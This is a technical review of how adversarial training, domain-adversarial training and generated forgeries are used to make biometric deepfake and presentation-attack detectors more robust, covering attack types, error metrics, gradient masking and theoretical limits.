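# Adversarial learning as a defence against deepfakes and presentation attacks on biometric authentication, and its known limits

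## How biometric checks are attacked and how detectors are scored

Biometric authentication automatically checks a person's identity from a bodily or behavioural trait, most often a face, a fingerprint or a voice. Phones, banking apps and border gates that compare travellers with their passport photos all rely on it. These traits are easy to copy. A printed photograph, a recording or a deepfake (a face or voice that a machine-learning model has generated or altered) may pass for the person. Many systems therefore run a second model, the detector, which decides whether a sample is bona fide (captured from a live person) or fake. Attackers try to fool the detector as well. Adversarial learning is a group of methods that train a detector against an opponent, in the hope of making it harder to fool in use. Test results for these methods depend on which attacks the testers tried, how much they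 let the attacker know and how they counted errors.

### Enrolment, verification and the detector

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for voice. At enrolment, the user records several samples. A neural network turns them into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same speaker, and the system stores it as a reference. At verification, someone claims to be that user and speaks, and the system computes a new embedding. A component called the matcher measures how similar the new embedding is to the stored one, often as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The system accepts the claim if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Face systems do the same with images.

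No two captures of one person are identical, so the threshold has to allow some variation. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the two resulting errors in its 2025 digital identity guidelines. The false non-match rate is the probability that a genuine user's sample fails to match, and the false match rate is the probability that an impostor's sample does match. The false match rate covers only impostors who present their own face or voice under another name, and leaves out those who imitate the victim. That omission is one of NIST's reasons for allowing biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator. Another is that biometric traits are not secret, since anyone can photograph a face and fingers leave prints on whatever they touch.

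A matcher measures likeness, so it tends to accept a good copy. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that tested face matchers with printed photos and screen replays. With a few exceptions, the matchers accepted over 90% of these copies. The notable exception also rejected many genuine users, and the results suggest that more accurate matchers are more prone to accept copies. A plausible reason is that a matcher becomes accurate by ignoring differences in lighting, camera and image quality, which often give a copy away. Results for masks are more mixed. Most algorithms in the older studies accepted more than 78% of 3D masks, but two commercial systems accepted at most 28.2% of a set of custom silicone masks.

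Voice matchers fail in the same way. In *SASV 2022*, Jung, Tak and colleagues (2022) measured the equal error rate (EER) of a strong speaker matcher, which is the error rate at the threshold where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. The EER was 1.63% when the impostors were other people using their own voices, and 23.83% when the trials also included synthetic and converted speech. A single attack can raise the EER far more than that average. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported a matcher with an EER of 2.48% on human impostors and almost 65% under one attack. An EER above 50% means that the typical fake scored as a closer match than the typical genuine recording.

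The common remedy is to put a detector in front of the matcher, so that rejected fakes never reach the comparison. Other designs combine the two scores into one. Either way, a genuine user can now be rejected because of the detector as well as the matcher. If each wrongly rejects 5% of genuine attempts, and does so independently, the pair rejects 9.75%.

### Four kinds of attack

Some terms for attacks on biometric checks describe how a fake reaches the system, and others describe how it was made. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays the fake to the sensor, while in an injection attack the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds the fake into the data stream. A deepfake is made with a generative model, while an adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. The terms can therefore overlap, since a deepfake video is a presentation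 attack when played on a tablet in front of a camera and an injection attack when fed into the data stream.

| Attack | Face example | Voice example | Kinds of test that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | A printed photo held up to the camera | A recording played to the microphone | Standard tests of face products; most tests of face detectors on unfamiliar data; replay tasks in voice challenges |
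| Injection attack | A video file that takes the place of the camera's picture | Synthetic speech sent straight into a phone line | Telephone tasks in voice challenges; a separate specification for products |
| Deepfake | One person's face swapped onto another's video | A cloned voice speaking words its owner never said | Voice challenges; tests of deepfake detectors on unfamiliar data |
| Adversarial example | A fake photo with faint pixel changes that lead the detector to accept it | A cloned recording with a faint added signal that has the same effect | Laboratory tests of adversarial training; transfer studies; the 2024 voice challenge |

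Passing a test for one row of the table is little evidence that a detector can handle the others. The international testing standard 30107-3, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, tested 82 face detectors for NIST, using only publicly documented types of physical fakes and no injection attacks. A separate European document, listed as iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection but not presentation attack testing.

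ASVspoof, the main public challenge for voice detectors, has changed the attacks it covers. The 2019 edition had separate tasks for injected speech and replayed speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added a deepfake task with no matcher, because the assumed attacker posts fabricated speech online to harm a reputation, not to get past a login. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) dropped replay and combined synthetic, converted and adversarially altered speech.

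*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that injects genuine footage of the victim. Detectors built to find artefacts cannot be expected to catch it, because the footage carries no trace of printing or generation, so the defence has to check the camera and the device. The paper also rates how likely each attack is, based on what it requires. It rates presentation attacks and deepfakes as high, injected genuine footage as medium, and digital adversarial examples as low, since the attacker needs some access to the model. Adversarial training directly targets digital adversarial examples, which the paper considers the least likely of the four.

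### How testers count errors

A detector, like a matcher, produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A false accept lets a fake through, and a false reject turns away a bona fide sample. The voice and face literatures use some other terms in opposite senses. Wang and colleagues call an accepted fake a "false alarm" and a rejected genuine recording a "miss", while Ngan and colleagues call an accepted fake a "miss" and a rejected genuine image a "false detection". In the ordinary sense, a false alarm is a bona fide sample that the detector flags as fake.

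The standard measures for faces are two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of presentation attacks that the detector classifies as bona fide, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that it classifies as attacks. ISO/IEC defines APCER separately for each "species" of fake, meaning fakes made in the same way from the same materials, because an average can hide a weakness to one species. In an example from the standard, two systems are tested on ten species. The first stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks overall. The second detects 85% of the attacks from every species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets in every time. The first system's worst APCER is therefore 100%, compared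 with 15% for the second.

Attack species also make detector scores harder to generalise than matcher scores. A tester can recruit people who resemble a matcher's users, and a second such group should produce a similar error rate, but nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible fakes. ISO/IEC estimates that known materials and their variations yield tens of thousands of species for fingerprints alone, and says that error rates measured on one set do not carry over to another.

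A related measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), is the share of attacks accepted by the whole system, including its comparison step. The 90% figures for printed photos and replays are IAPARs.

Adjusting a detector's threshold to reduce one error raises the other, so an APCER is hard to interpret without the corresponding BPCER. Ngan and colleagues report APCER with BPCER held at 1%, which suits a border gate with long queues and few frauds. They also report BPCER with APCER held at 1%, which suits access to a bank account. Algorithms can rank differently on the two measures. On one undisclosed type of fake, the algorithm that came first on the bank measure was not among the ten best on the border measure.

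Several summary figures fold both errors into one number:

- The EER, as defined above, uses the threshold at which the two errors are equal. Testers find that threshold afterwards, using the correct answers.
- Half total error rate is the average of the false accept and false reject rates, ideally at a threshold fixed beforehand on other data. The face literature also averages APCER and BPCER, under the name ACER.
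- AUC, the area under the curve that plots accepted genuine samples against accepted fakes at every threshold, equals the probability that a random bona fide sample scores as more genuine than a random fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A detector's measured error can depend on whether its threshold was fixed in advance or chosen on the test data. If a new camera shifts all of a detector's scores upwards by the same amount, the samples stay in the same order, so EER and AUC do not change, but the detector accepts many more fakes at the old threshold. Half total error rate reflects that failure if the testers kept the old threshold, but not if they chose a new one on the test data. AUC also averages over thresholds no operator would choose, so a detector can have an AUC of 0.99 and still accept half of all fakes when set to reject 1% of genuine users. This happens if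 half the fakes score higher than 2% of genuine samples and lower than the other 98%, while the remaining fakes score below all genuine samples.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarially altered fakes that the detector accepts. It also depends on the threshold. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) applies the measure to face matchers and observes that each matcher needs its own threshold to reach the same false accept rate. Papers also differ in which fakes they include in the denominator. If a detector accepts 10 of 100 fakes before any adversarial change and 55 afterwards, including the original 10, the attack success rate is 55%. A paper that counts only the 90 fakes the detector originally caught would report 45 of 90, or 50%.

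None of these figures measures how much harm a missed fake does. Todisco and colleagues found that the voice attack that was hardest to detect had little effect on the matcher, whose EER under it was 3.92%. The attack that raised the matcher's EER to almost 65% was among the easier ones to detect.

### Repeated tries and rare attacks

Error rates usually refer to one try, but attackers can often try again. If a detector accepts a fake with probability 5% per try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 14.3% for three tries, 26.5% for six and 40.1% for ten. NIST's guidelines permit up to ten consecutive failures before a forced delay where a qualifying detector is in place.

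Independence is a strong assumption. An attacker who offers the same photograph six times will probably get the same answer each time, so the total stays nearer 5%. One who changes the fake after each refusal may do better than 26.5%. Retries also help honest users. If genuine rejections were independent, a 5% false reject rate would lock out about one user in 8,000 after three tries. This is why operators tend to accept some false rejects to keep false accepts low.

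The EER also does not reflect how rare attacks are. Suppose a detector has an EER of 5% and is set at the corresponding threshold. If 5% of login attempts are attacks, as Wang and colleagues assume when they set costs for ASVspoof 5, then 10,000 attempts include 500 fakes and 9,500 genuine attempts. The detector catches 475 fakes and flags 475 genuine attempts, so half of its alarms are false. If one attempt in 1,000 is an attack, then in 100,000 attempts the detector catches 95 of 100 fakes and flags 4,995 of 99,900 genuine attempts, so 98.1% of its alarms are false. The EER is 5% in both cases because each of its two error rates is calculated within one class, so the mix of classes does not affect it.

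Cost functions are meant to correct this by weighting the errors. Wang and colleagues set the cost of accepting a fake at ten times that of rejecting a genuine speaker. When attacks make up 5% of attempts, the false reject rate still gets 1.9 times the weight of the false accept rate, because genuine speakers are far more numerous. If only one attempt in 1,000 were an attack, the same costs would give the false reject rate almost 100 times the weight.

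### What the attacker knows

Tests of adversarial examples also need to specify what the attacker knows. Kamel and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker has part of this, and a black-box attacker has none of it and works from the system's responses or from a substitute model. The substitute is useful because adversarial examples often transfer, so an example made for one detector also succeeds against another. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) notes that black-box attacks on face systems often exploit this transferability.

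An attack is adaptive if it is computed against the defended detector itself, however much the attacker knows about that detector's internals. Suppose researchers use an ordinary detector's internals to compute adversarial examples, retrain the detector, and then run the old examples through the retrained version. They may call the test white-box because they had full access to the earlier model, but they have measured how well the attack transfers from the old detector to the new one. A black-box attacker who works from the defended detector's own responses is adaptive despite knowing nothing of its internals.

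A test that uses only old attacks gives a lower bound on the risk from an opponent who studies a new defence, though people often read the result as an upper bound. The opponent can still use every old attack and can also look for new ones, so their best success rate is at least as high as the best rate in the test, and may be much higher.

Ibsen and colleagues provide an example from outside adversarial learning. Existing face detectors did only moderately well on faces printed on T-shirts, with an EER of about 12.5% for the best of five methods. They then wrote a check that compares the position of the detected face with that of the detected body, and it perfectly separated 1,608 T-shirt attacks from 152 bona fide presentations. The attacks came from an existing database, so none of the people wearing the shirts was trying to get past the new check. The result shows that the check recognises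 the known attack, but does not show how well it would work once attackers knew about it.

ISO/IEC similarly notes that attackers using physical fakes look for any weakness, that a different tester may achieve a higher or lower error rate with the same species of fake, and that practice can raise the rate further. Bringer (2024), in *Brief comments on 63B-4*, a public comment on NIST's draft guidelines, went further and argued that the test-based evaluations developed so far fail to catch the vulnerabilities of state-of-the-art products. Bringer preferred security evaluations, in which the evaluator tries to find a way through. The final guidelines recommend following such methods.

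ASVspoof 5 falls between a fixed test and an adaptive one. Its contributors tuned their fake voices against substitute detectors that the organisers had trained, not against the detectors that participants later submitted. A fully adaptive test would let attackers tune their attacks against each submitted detector. Even then, a low attack success rate may only mean that the tester gave up too early, so how hard the tester tried matters as much as whether the test is called adaptive.

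## Three training methods called adversarial learning

Adversarial learning refers to three methods, each of which trains the detector against a different opponent. Adversarial training searches for small changes to existing samples that make the detector misclassify them, then trains the detector on the altered samples with their true labels. Domain-adversarial training uses a second network that learns to recognise which dataset, camera, channel or speaker a sample came from, and trains the detector to learn features that do not reveal this. The third method trains the detector on adversarially generated forgeries, which are new fakes from a generator trained to make the detector err.

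In all three methods, training adjusts one part of the system to lower a measure of error and another part to raise it. This may be why authors often use one method's name for another. *Self-supervised Learning of Adversarial Example* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "adversarial training" for a method that generates forgeries. The methods have different aims, however, and a detector that withstands faint pixel changes may still fail on pictures from an unfamiliar camera.

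### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the weakness behind these examples with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear detector has 1,000 inputs with a weight of 0.01 each, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.02. Changing one input moves the score by at most 0.0002. If the attacker changes all 1,000 inputs by 0.02 in the same direction, the score moves by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2, which may be enough to carry a fake over the threshold.

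The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than before. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so with the same average weight and limit per input, the score could move by about 39.

If each of the 1,000 changes had a random sign, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical net effect would be about 0.006, roughly a thirtieth of the coordinated effect. Training on noisy samples is therefore a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both on a classifier of handwritten digits. Without either, it misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Two versions trained on noisy samples misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

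Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that designers make them behave mostly linearly because this makes them easier to train.

The linear case also shows how training can help. An attacker can move the score by at most the limit per input multiplied by the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 in the example. Training on the worst-case samples penalises any sample that scores within 0.2 of the threshold, and the detector can reduce the penalty by relying on fewer, stronger cues. If ten inputs with a weight of 0.1 each worked as well, the weights would sum to 1 and the attacker could move the score by only 0.02. When the useful evidence is spread thinly over a thousand inputs, however, the detector must either lose some accuracy on clean samples or leave its score easy to move.

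### The objective of adversarial training

Adversarial training in its current form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They began by specifying what the attacker may do, as a set S of allowed changes. For images, S usually lets every pixel vary by up to a small fixed amount. Training should then solve this problem:

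min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a sample, y its true label, θ the detector's parameters and δ a change to the sample. L is the loss, a number that is large when the detector is wrong, and E is the average over all samples. If S contained only δ = 0, the formula would describe ordinary training.

The inner step, the maximisation, holds the detector fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. For a printed photo of a face, this is the change that most increases the detector's bona fide score. The outer step, the minimisation, adjusts the detector to reduce its loss on the altered photo, which is still labelled "fake". The adjusted detector has different weak points, so training repeats the search for each new batch of samples.

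If the loss is small for every change in S, no change in S can fool the detector on those samples. The guarantee does not cover changes outside S, such as a larger alteration, a silicone mask or a new camera.

Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a neural network of practical size, so training approximates it using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each input affects the loss. Mądry and colleagues followed the gradient in several steps. To test the approximation, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from two standard sets. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The researchers inferred that other gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes, but conceded that isolated worse ones might exist. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method made their best network less vulnerable,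 but it still classified only 46% of images correctly under their strongest attack.

Clean samples can also take part in training. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted average:

α × (loss on the clean sample) + (1 − α) × (loss on the altered sample)

They set α to 0.5. A higher α favours accuracy on clean samples, which matters to a biometric system because errors on clean samples include rejecting genuine users. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered samples. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*, applied the method to voice detectors in two phases, training first on clean recordings and then on altered recordings with their true labels. The second phase altered genuine recordings as well as fakes, although an impostor benefits only from fakes that pass.

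### Catastrophic overfitting

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the inner search. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) note in *Fast is better than free* that a search of N steps makes training about N times slower, and that earlier work had needed 80 hours on CIFAR-10. They replaced the search with a single step from a random starting point and used other shortcuts. After six minutes of training, their network classified 45% of images correctly under a multi-step attack, about the same accuracy as the slow method.

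Single-step training can also fail badly. One of their networks classified 85% of clean images correctly but 0% under the multi-step attack, a failure they called catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a network that failed this way around its thirteenth pass through the training data. Its accuracy under the single-step attack suddenly rose, on training and test images alike, while its accuracy under the multi-step attack suddenly fell. The network had overfitted to the single-step attack rather than to the training images, so testing it on new images with the same attack does not expose the problem. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this collapse from ordinary robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack declines gradually.

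Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that catastrophic overfitting still lacks a systematic and intuitive explanation. They propose that it resembles a backdoor, a hidden pattern that controls a model's output whenever it appears. On this view, the changes added to images in training act as a weak trigger, and the network learns to respond to the trigger instead of the image. Their repairs include retraining affected networks and restricting unusually large weights.

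Developers can detect catastrophic overfitting without knowing its cause. Wong and colleagues ran a multi-step attack on a small batch of samples during training and stopped when accuracy collapsed. Stopping early raised the failed network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 39%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85% to 71%. Starting the training attack's search from a random point worked better, giving 44% accuracy under attack and 85% on clean images. For a biometric detector, accuracy against the training attack alone cannot rule out catastrophic overfitting.

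### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can also make a weak detector look strong. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) defines it as an effect of defences that, intentionally or not, make a model's gradients less useful. Attacks that rely on gradients then succeed less often, although the model may be just as vulnerable to other attacks.

If a detector rounds its score to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded score unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so a search that relies on it has no direction to follow. Inputs that would fool the detector still exist, but the search misses them. The gradient can also become useless because the detector behaves randomly at test time, or because the numbers are too small or too large to compute with.

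*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes defences whose design makes masking unavoidable from networks that learn masking during training. Adversarial training can produce learned masking. Its loss falls when the inner search finds no harmful change, which can happen because none exists or because the network has made such changes hard to find. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) likens this to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It also warns that a defence may depend on masking even when its designers tried to avoid it.

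The usual checks rely on the fact that a stronger attacker should never do worse than a weaker one:

- Attacks that use gradients should succeed more often than attacks that do not.
- White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box attacks.
- The attack success rate should rise as the tester allows larger changes. It should reach 100% with no limit, because an unlimited change could turn any fake into an exact copy of a genuine sample.
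- Accuracy should fall only slightly when the tester searches longer within the same limit.

A failed check is a warning of gradient masking, but passing every check does not rule it out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat five such checks as a sufficient test. They produced a counterexample that passed all five even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measures of it that need little computation.

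Because of these failures, testers keep trying stronger attacks. In 2020, Wong and colleagues listed defences that stronger attacks had defeated, and noted that adversarial training with a multi-step search was still holding up.

### Domain-adversarial training

Detectors also fail on samples without adversarial changes. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the problem to recording devices, backgrounds and lighting, which change the image but have no bearing on whether the face is real. A detector may learn to rely on them. If most fakes in its training data came from one camera, for example, it can score well by recognising that camera. Domain-adversarial training tries to remove such information from the features the detector uses.

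Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide the network into three parts. A feature extractor turns each sample into a list of numbers, its features. A label predictor uses the features for the main task, which for a detector is to separate bona fide samples from fakes. A domain classifier uses the same features to identify the sample's domain, meaning the source it came from. In shortened form, the objective is:

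E(θf, θy, θd) = Ly(θf, θy) − λ × Ld(θf, θd)

Ly is the label predictor's loss and Ld is the domain classifier's loss. The θ symbols are the parameters of the extractor, the label predictor and the domain classifier, and λ sets the balance between the losses. Training adjusts the extractor and label predictor to minimise E, and the domain classifier to maximise it. Because Ld is subtracted, the domain classifier increases E by identifying domains well, while the extractor reduces E by producing features that help the label predictor but not the domain classifier.

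*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), an earlier paper from the same project, describes a simple way to train all the parts together. It places a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier. Training then repeats these steps:

1. A batch of samples from several domains passes through the extractor. The features go to both classifiers, and the reversal layer passes them on unchanged.
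2. The label predictor and the domain classifier make their predictions, and the training program computes the two losses.
3. Each classifier's parameters move in the direction that reduces its own loss, so the domain classifier gets better at recognising domains.
4. The gradients travel back towards the extractor. On the way, the reversal layer multiplies the domain classifier's gradient by −λ.
5. The extractor's parameters move in the direction that lowers the label loss and raises the domain loss.

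Without the reversal, step 5 would make the domains easier to tell apart, because that would lower the domain classifier's loss. Only the extractor and the label predictor remain in use after training.

The domain classifier is unreliable at first, so developers may increase λ gradually. *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a schedule that starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

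Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They trained the network on labelled points from the crescents and 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the domain-adversarial one classified all of them correctly.

That experiment gave the network unlabelled samples from the domain it would encounter later. Developers of a face detector often lack such samples because they do not know which cameras customers will use. Jia and colleagues therefore align several known datasets with one another and hope that the shared features also work on an unknown one. This approach is at a disadvantage because the training data includes no samples from the new camera.

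Features may contain domain information even when a domain classifier performs no better than chance, because the classifier may be too weak to detect it. Ganin and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label predictor.

### What the method hides from the detector

The domain labels determine which differences the method hides. Labels that identify the dataset cover everything that differs between datasets, including cameras, lighting and participants. Labels can instead identify the camera, the phone channel or the speaker.

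The detector doesn't need to know who is speaking, because the matcher recognises the voice and the detector only has to recognise fakes. Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection*, found that speaker identity can be a shortcut. They sorted the ASVspoof 5 training recordings into 32 clusters of similar voices. The genuine recordings fell into a few clusters, and most clusters contained only fakes, so a detector could do well in training by learning which voices belonged to the fakes. Speech generators add to the problem because their output tends towards a typical voice of their own.

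One detector is trained alongside a network branch that predicts the voice embeddings produced by a separate speaker recogniser. A gradient reversal layer pushes the detector's features to carry less speaker information. The spoofing data need no speaker labels because the recogniser supplies the targets.

Dao and colleagues also warn that removing speaker information too aggressively can discard cues that help to detect fakes. For example, if a trace of synthesis is stronger in certain voices, removing everything that identifies those voices may remove the trace too. They therefore limit how much information reaches the speaker-predicting part, so that the reversal acts mainly on the dominant speaker cues.

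### Aligning only the bona fide samples

The same risk applies to face detectors when the types of fake differ between datasets. If the fakes in one dataset are all printed photos and those in another are all masks, a feature that detects paper texture is useful, but it also shows which dataset a fake came from. Training that makes all samples look alike across datasets will tend to suppress that feature.

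Jia and colleagues avoid this by aligning only the real faces. They reason that datasets of real faces should differ little because they all come from photographing real people, while fakes vary with the type of attack and how it was recorded. Forcing fakes into one compact group would be difficult and could reduce accuracy on new datasets. They present the similarity of real faces across datasets as a conjecture. It is plausible mainly as a claim that real faces vary less than fakes, since cameras and lighting affect real faces too.

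In this method, the domain classifier receives features from genuine faces only, and the reversal layer makes those features indistinguishable across datasets. An asymmetric triplet loss pulls all genuine faces together, keeps them away from the fakes and keeps fakes from different datasets apart. With three training datasets, this loss works with four groups, one of genuine faces and three of fakes. The full objective adds the domain classifier's loss and the triplet loss to the ordinary classification loss. The aim is a tight region of genuine faces with a boundary close around it, so that an unfamiliar fake is more likely to fall outside.

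Jiang and colleagues describe some methods that align all samples together and others that align genuine samples with genuine and fake with fake. They cite other researchers who argue that competition between the extractor and the domain classifier makes training unstable and slow. They themselves criticise these methods for assuming that the new dataset contains the same types of attack as the old ones. The detectors tend to overfit to the attacks they have seen and handle new types poorly.

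### Adversarially generated forgeries

New types of fake are what the third method is for, and it grew out of a technique for generating images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a sample. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a sample x is genuine. The objective is:

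min over G of max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator first trains on a batch of genuine and generated samples. The generator then changes so that the discriminator rates its output as more likely to be genuine. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

A discriminator already does something like a detector's job, so it is tempting to keep it and discard the generator. The mathematics suggests caution. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

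p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

where p(x) is how common a sample is among genuine data and g(x) how common it is among generated data. If genuine samples of some kind are three times as common as generated ones, the output is 0.75. At the ideal end of the game the generator copies the genuine data perfectly, and the discriminator outputs one half for everything. It is then useless as a detector.

Real training does not reliably reach that point. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the conditions for guaranteed convergence do not hold when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. A discriminator from training that has not converged can still be useful, but it has learned the faults of one generator at one stage of training. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator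 may produce very little variety, which would leave a detector with a narrow range of fakes to learn from.

Engelsma and Jain (2019), in *Generalizing Fingerprint Spoof Detector*, tested discriminators as detectors of fake fingerprints. They trained three generator-discriminator pairs on 8,330 images of live fingers, one pair for each type of image from their reader. They then discarded the generators and used the discriminators' outputs as scores. They hypothesized that features separating live fingerprints from computer-generated ones would also separate live fingers from moulded ones. They did not train the networks on physical fakes, but they used about 120 of them to decide when to stop training.

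The approach beat a conventional detector, trained on both live and fake fingerprints, on 7 of 12 materials that the conventional detector had not seen. The evidence for discriminators alone is weaker, because one of the five models averaged into the final score was not a discriminator. Engelsma and Jain also found that the generator failed to learn when they tried deeper discriminators, so a stronger detector can disrupt the adversarial training it depends on.

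Chen and colleagues instead use a generator to search for forgeries that the current detector classifies poorly. Their generator takes a genuine face and a known fake and chooses which part of the fake to blend into the genuine face, and how. As before, the detector is trained to minimise its total loss and the generator to maximise it. Because some of the generator's choices are discrete, gradients cannot pass through them, so the generator is trained using the size of the detector's loss as a reward. The detector learns to recognise forgeries and to identify the altered region and the type of blending. The generator's choices supply the labels for these two extra tasks, so no human labelling is needed. After training, only the detector is used.

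Chen and colleagues' method resembles adversarial training, because both look for the samples on which the current detector does worst. Adversarial training searches among tiny changes to a given sample, while Chen and colleagues search among visibly different composites. Their generator chooses from only ten facial regions and three blending techniques, and it takes its material from fakes already in the training set. The search would never produce a wholly synthesised face, because such a face has no blended region.

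### The three methods compared

| Method | What varies in training | What it is meant to protect against | What it does not address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small changes to existing samples, recomputed against the current detector | Adversarial examples within the limits set in training | Larger or different changes, new types of fake, unfamiliar cameras and channels |
| Domain-adversarial training | The detector's features, which change until a second network cannot tell the dataset, camera, channel or speaker | Errors on genuine and fake samples from unfamiliar sources | Adversarial examples, and types of fake missing from the training datasets |
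| Adversarially generated forgeries | The fakes, which a generator adapts to the detector's current errors | Types of forgery missing from the original training data | Forgeries outside the generator's range, adversarial examples, changes of camera or channel |

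## What theory promises and what it rules out

Better training may fix some weaknesses of adversarial learning, but others are mathematical limits that no training can remove. Several theorems help distinguish the two. Each depends on assumptions about the data, and biometric samples satisfy some of these assumptions better than others.

### Accuracy against robustness

Adversarial training often lowers a model's accuracy on clean samples. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that on some data this trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable, even with unlimited training data. The proof uses an artificial classification task, which can serve as a simplified model of telling bona fide samples from fakes. One strong cue indicates the right class 95% of the time. Many other cues are only weakly informative individually, but their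 average indicates the right class over 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every cue slightly cannot reverse the strong cue, but can make the weak cues point to the wrong class.

After the attack, most fakes combine a strong cue for "fake" with weak cues for "bona fide". About 5% of unaltered bona fide samples show the same combination, because their strong cue happens to be wrong. The detector cannot distinguish the two groups, so rejecting the altered fakes means rejecting these bona fide samples too. The combination is 19 times as common among altered fakes (95% against 5%), so the share of altered fakes that the detector catches is at most 19 times the share of bona fide samples it rejects. If it rejects 1% of bona fide samples, it catches at most 19% of altered fakes. The theorem sets a matching limit on overall accuracy, so a classifier that is right on 99% of clean samples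 is right on at most 19% of altered ones.

The faint traces that printing or speech synthesis leaves plausibly resemble the weak cues. The limit becomes less strict as the strong cue becomes more reliable. If a depth sensor distinguished flat photographs from real faces 99.9% of the time, and the attacker could not reverse its reading, a detector could rely on that cue alone and be 99.9% accurate with or without the attack.

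Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the clean error. Boundary error is the share of samples that the classifier gets right but that an allowed change could push across its decision boundary. This equation holds for any classifier and any data. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

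min over f of E[ φ(f(x) × y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x) × f(x′) / λ) ]

The score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and y is the true label, +1 or −1. The sample x′ is any allowed alteration of x, and φ is a loss that shrinks as its input grows. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean samples, and the second penalises decisions that an allowed change can reverse, whether or not they were right. A smaller λ puts more weight on the second term.

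On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues raised that weight (1/λ) from 0.1 to 5. Accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

### Disputes over the trade-off

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in real images. If any two samples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is both accurate and robust, because an input moved by less than r is still closer to its own class. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because its classes overlap.

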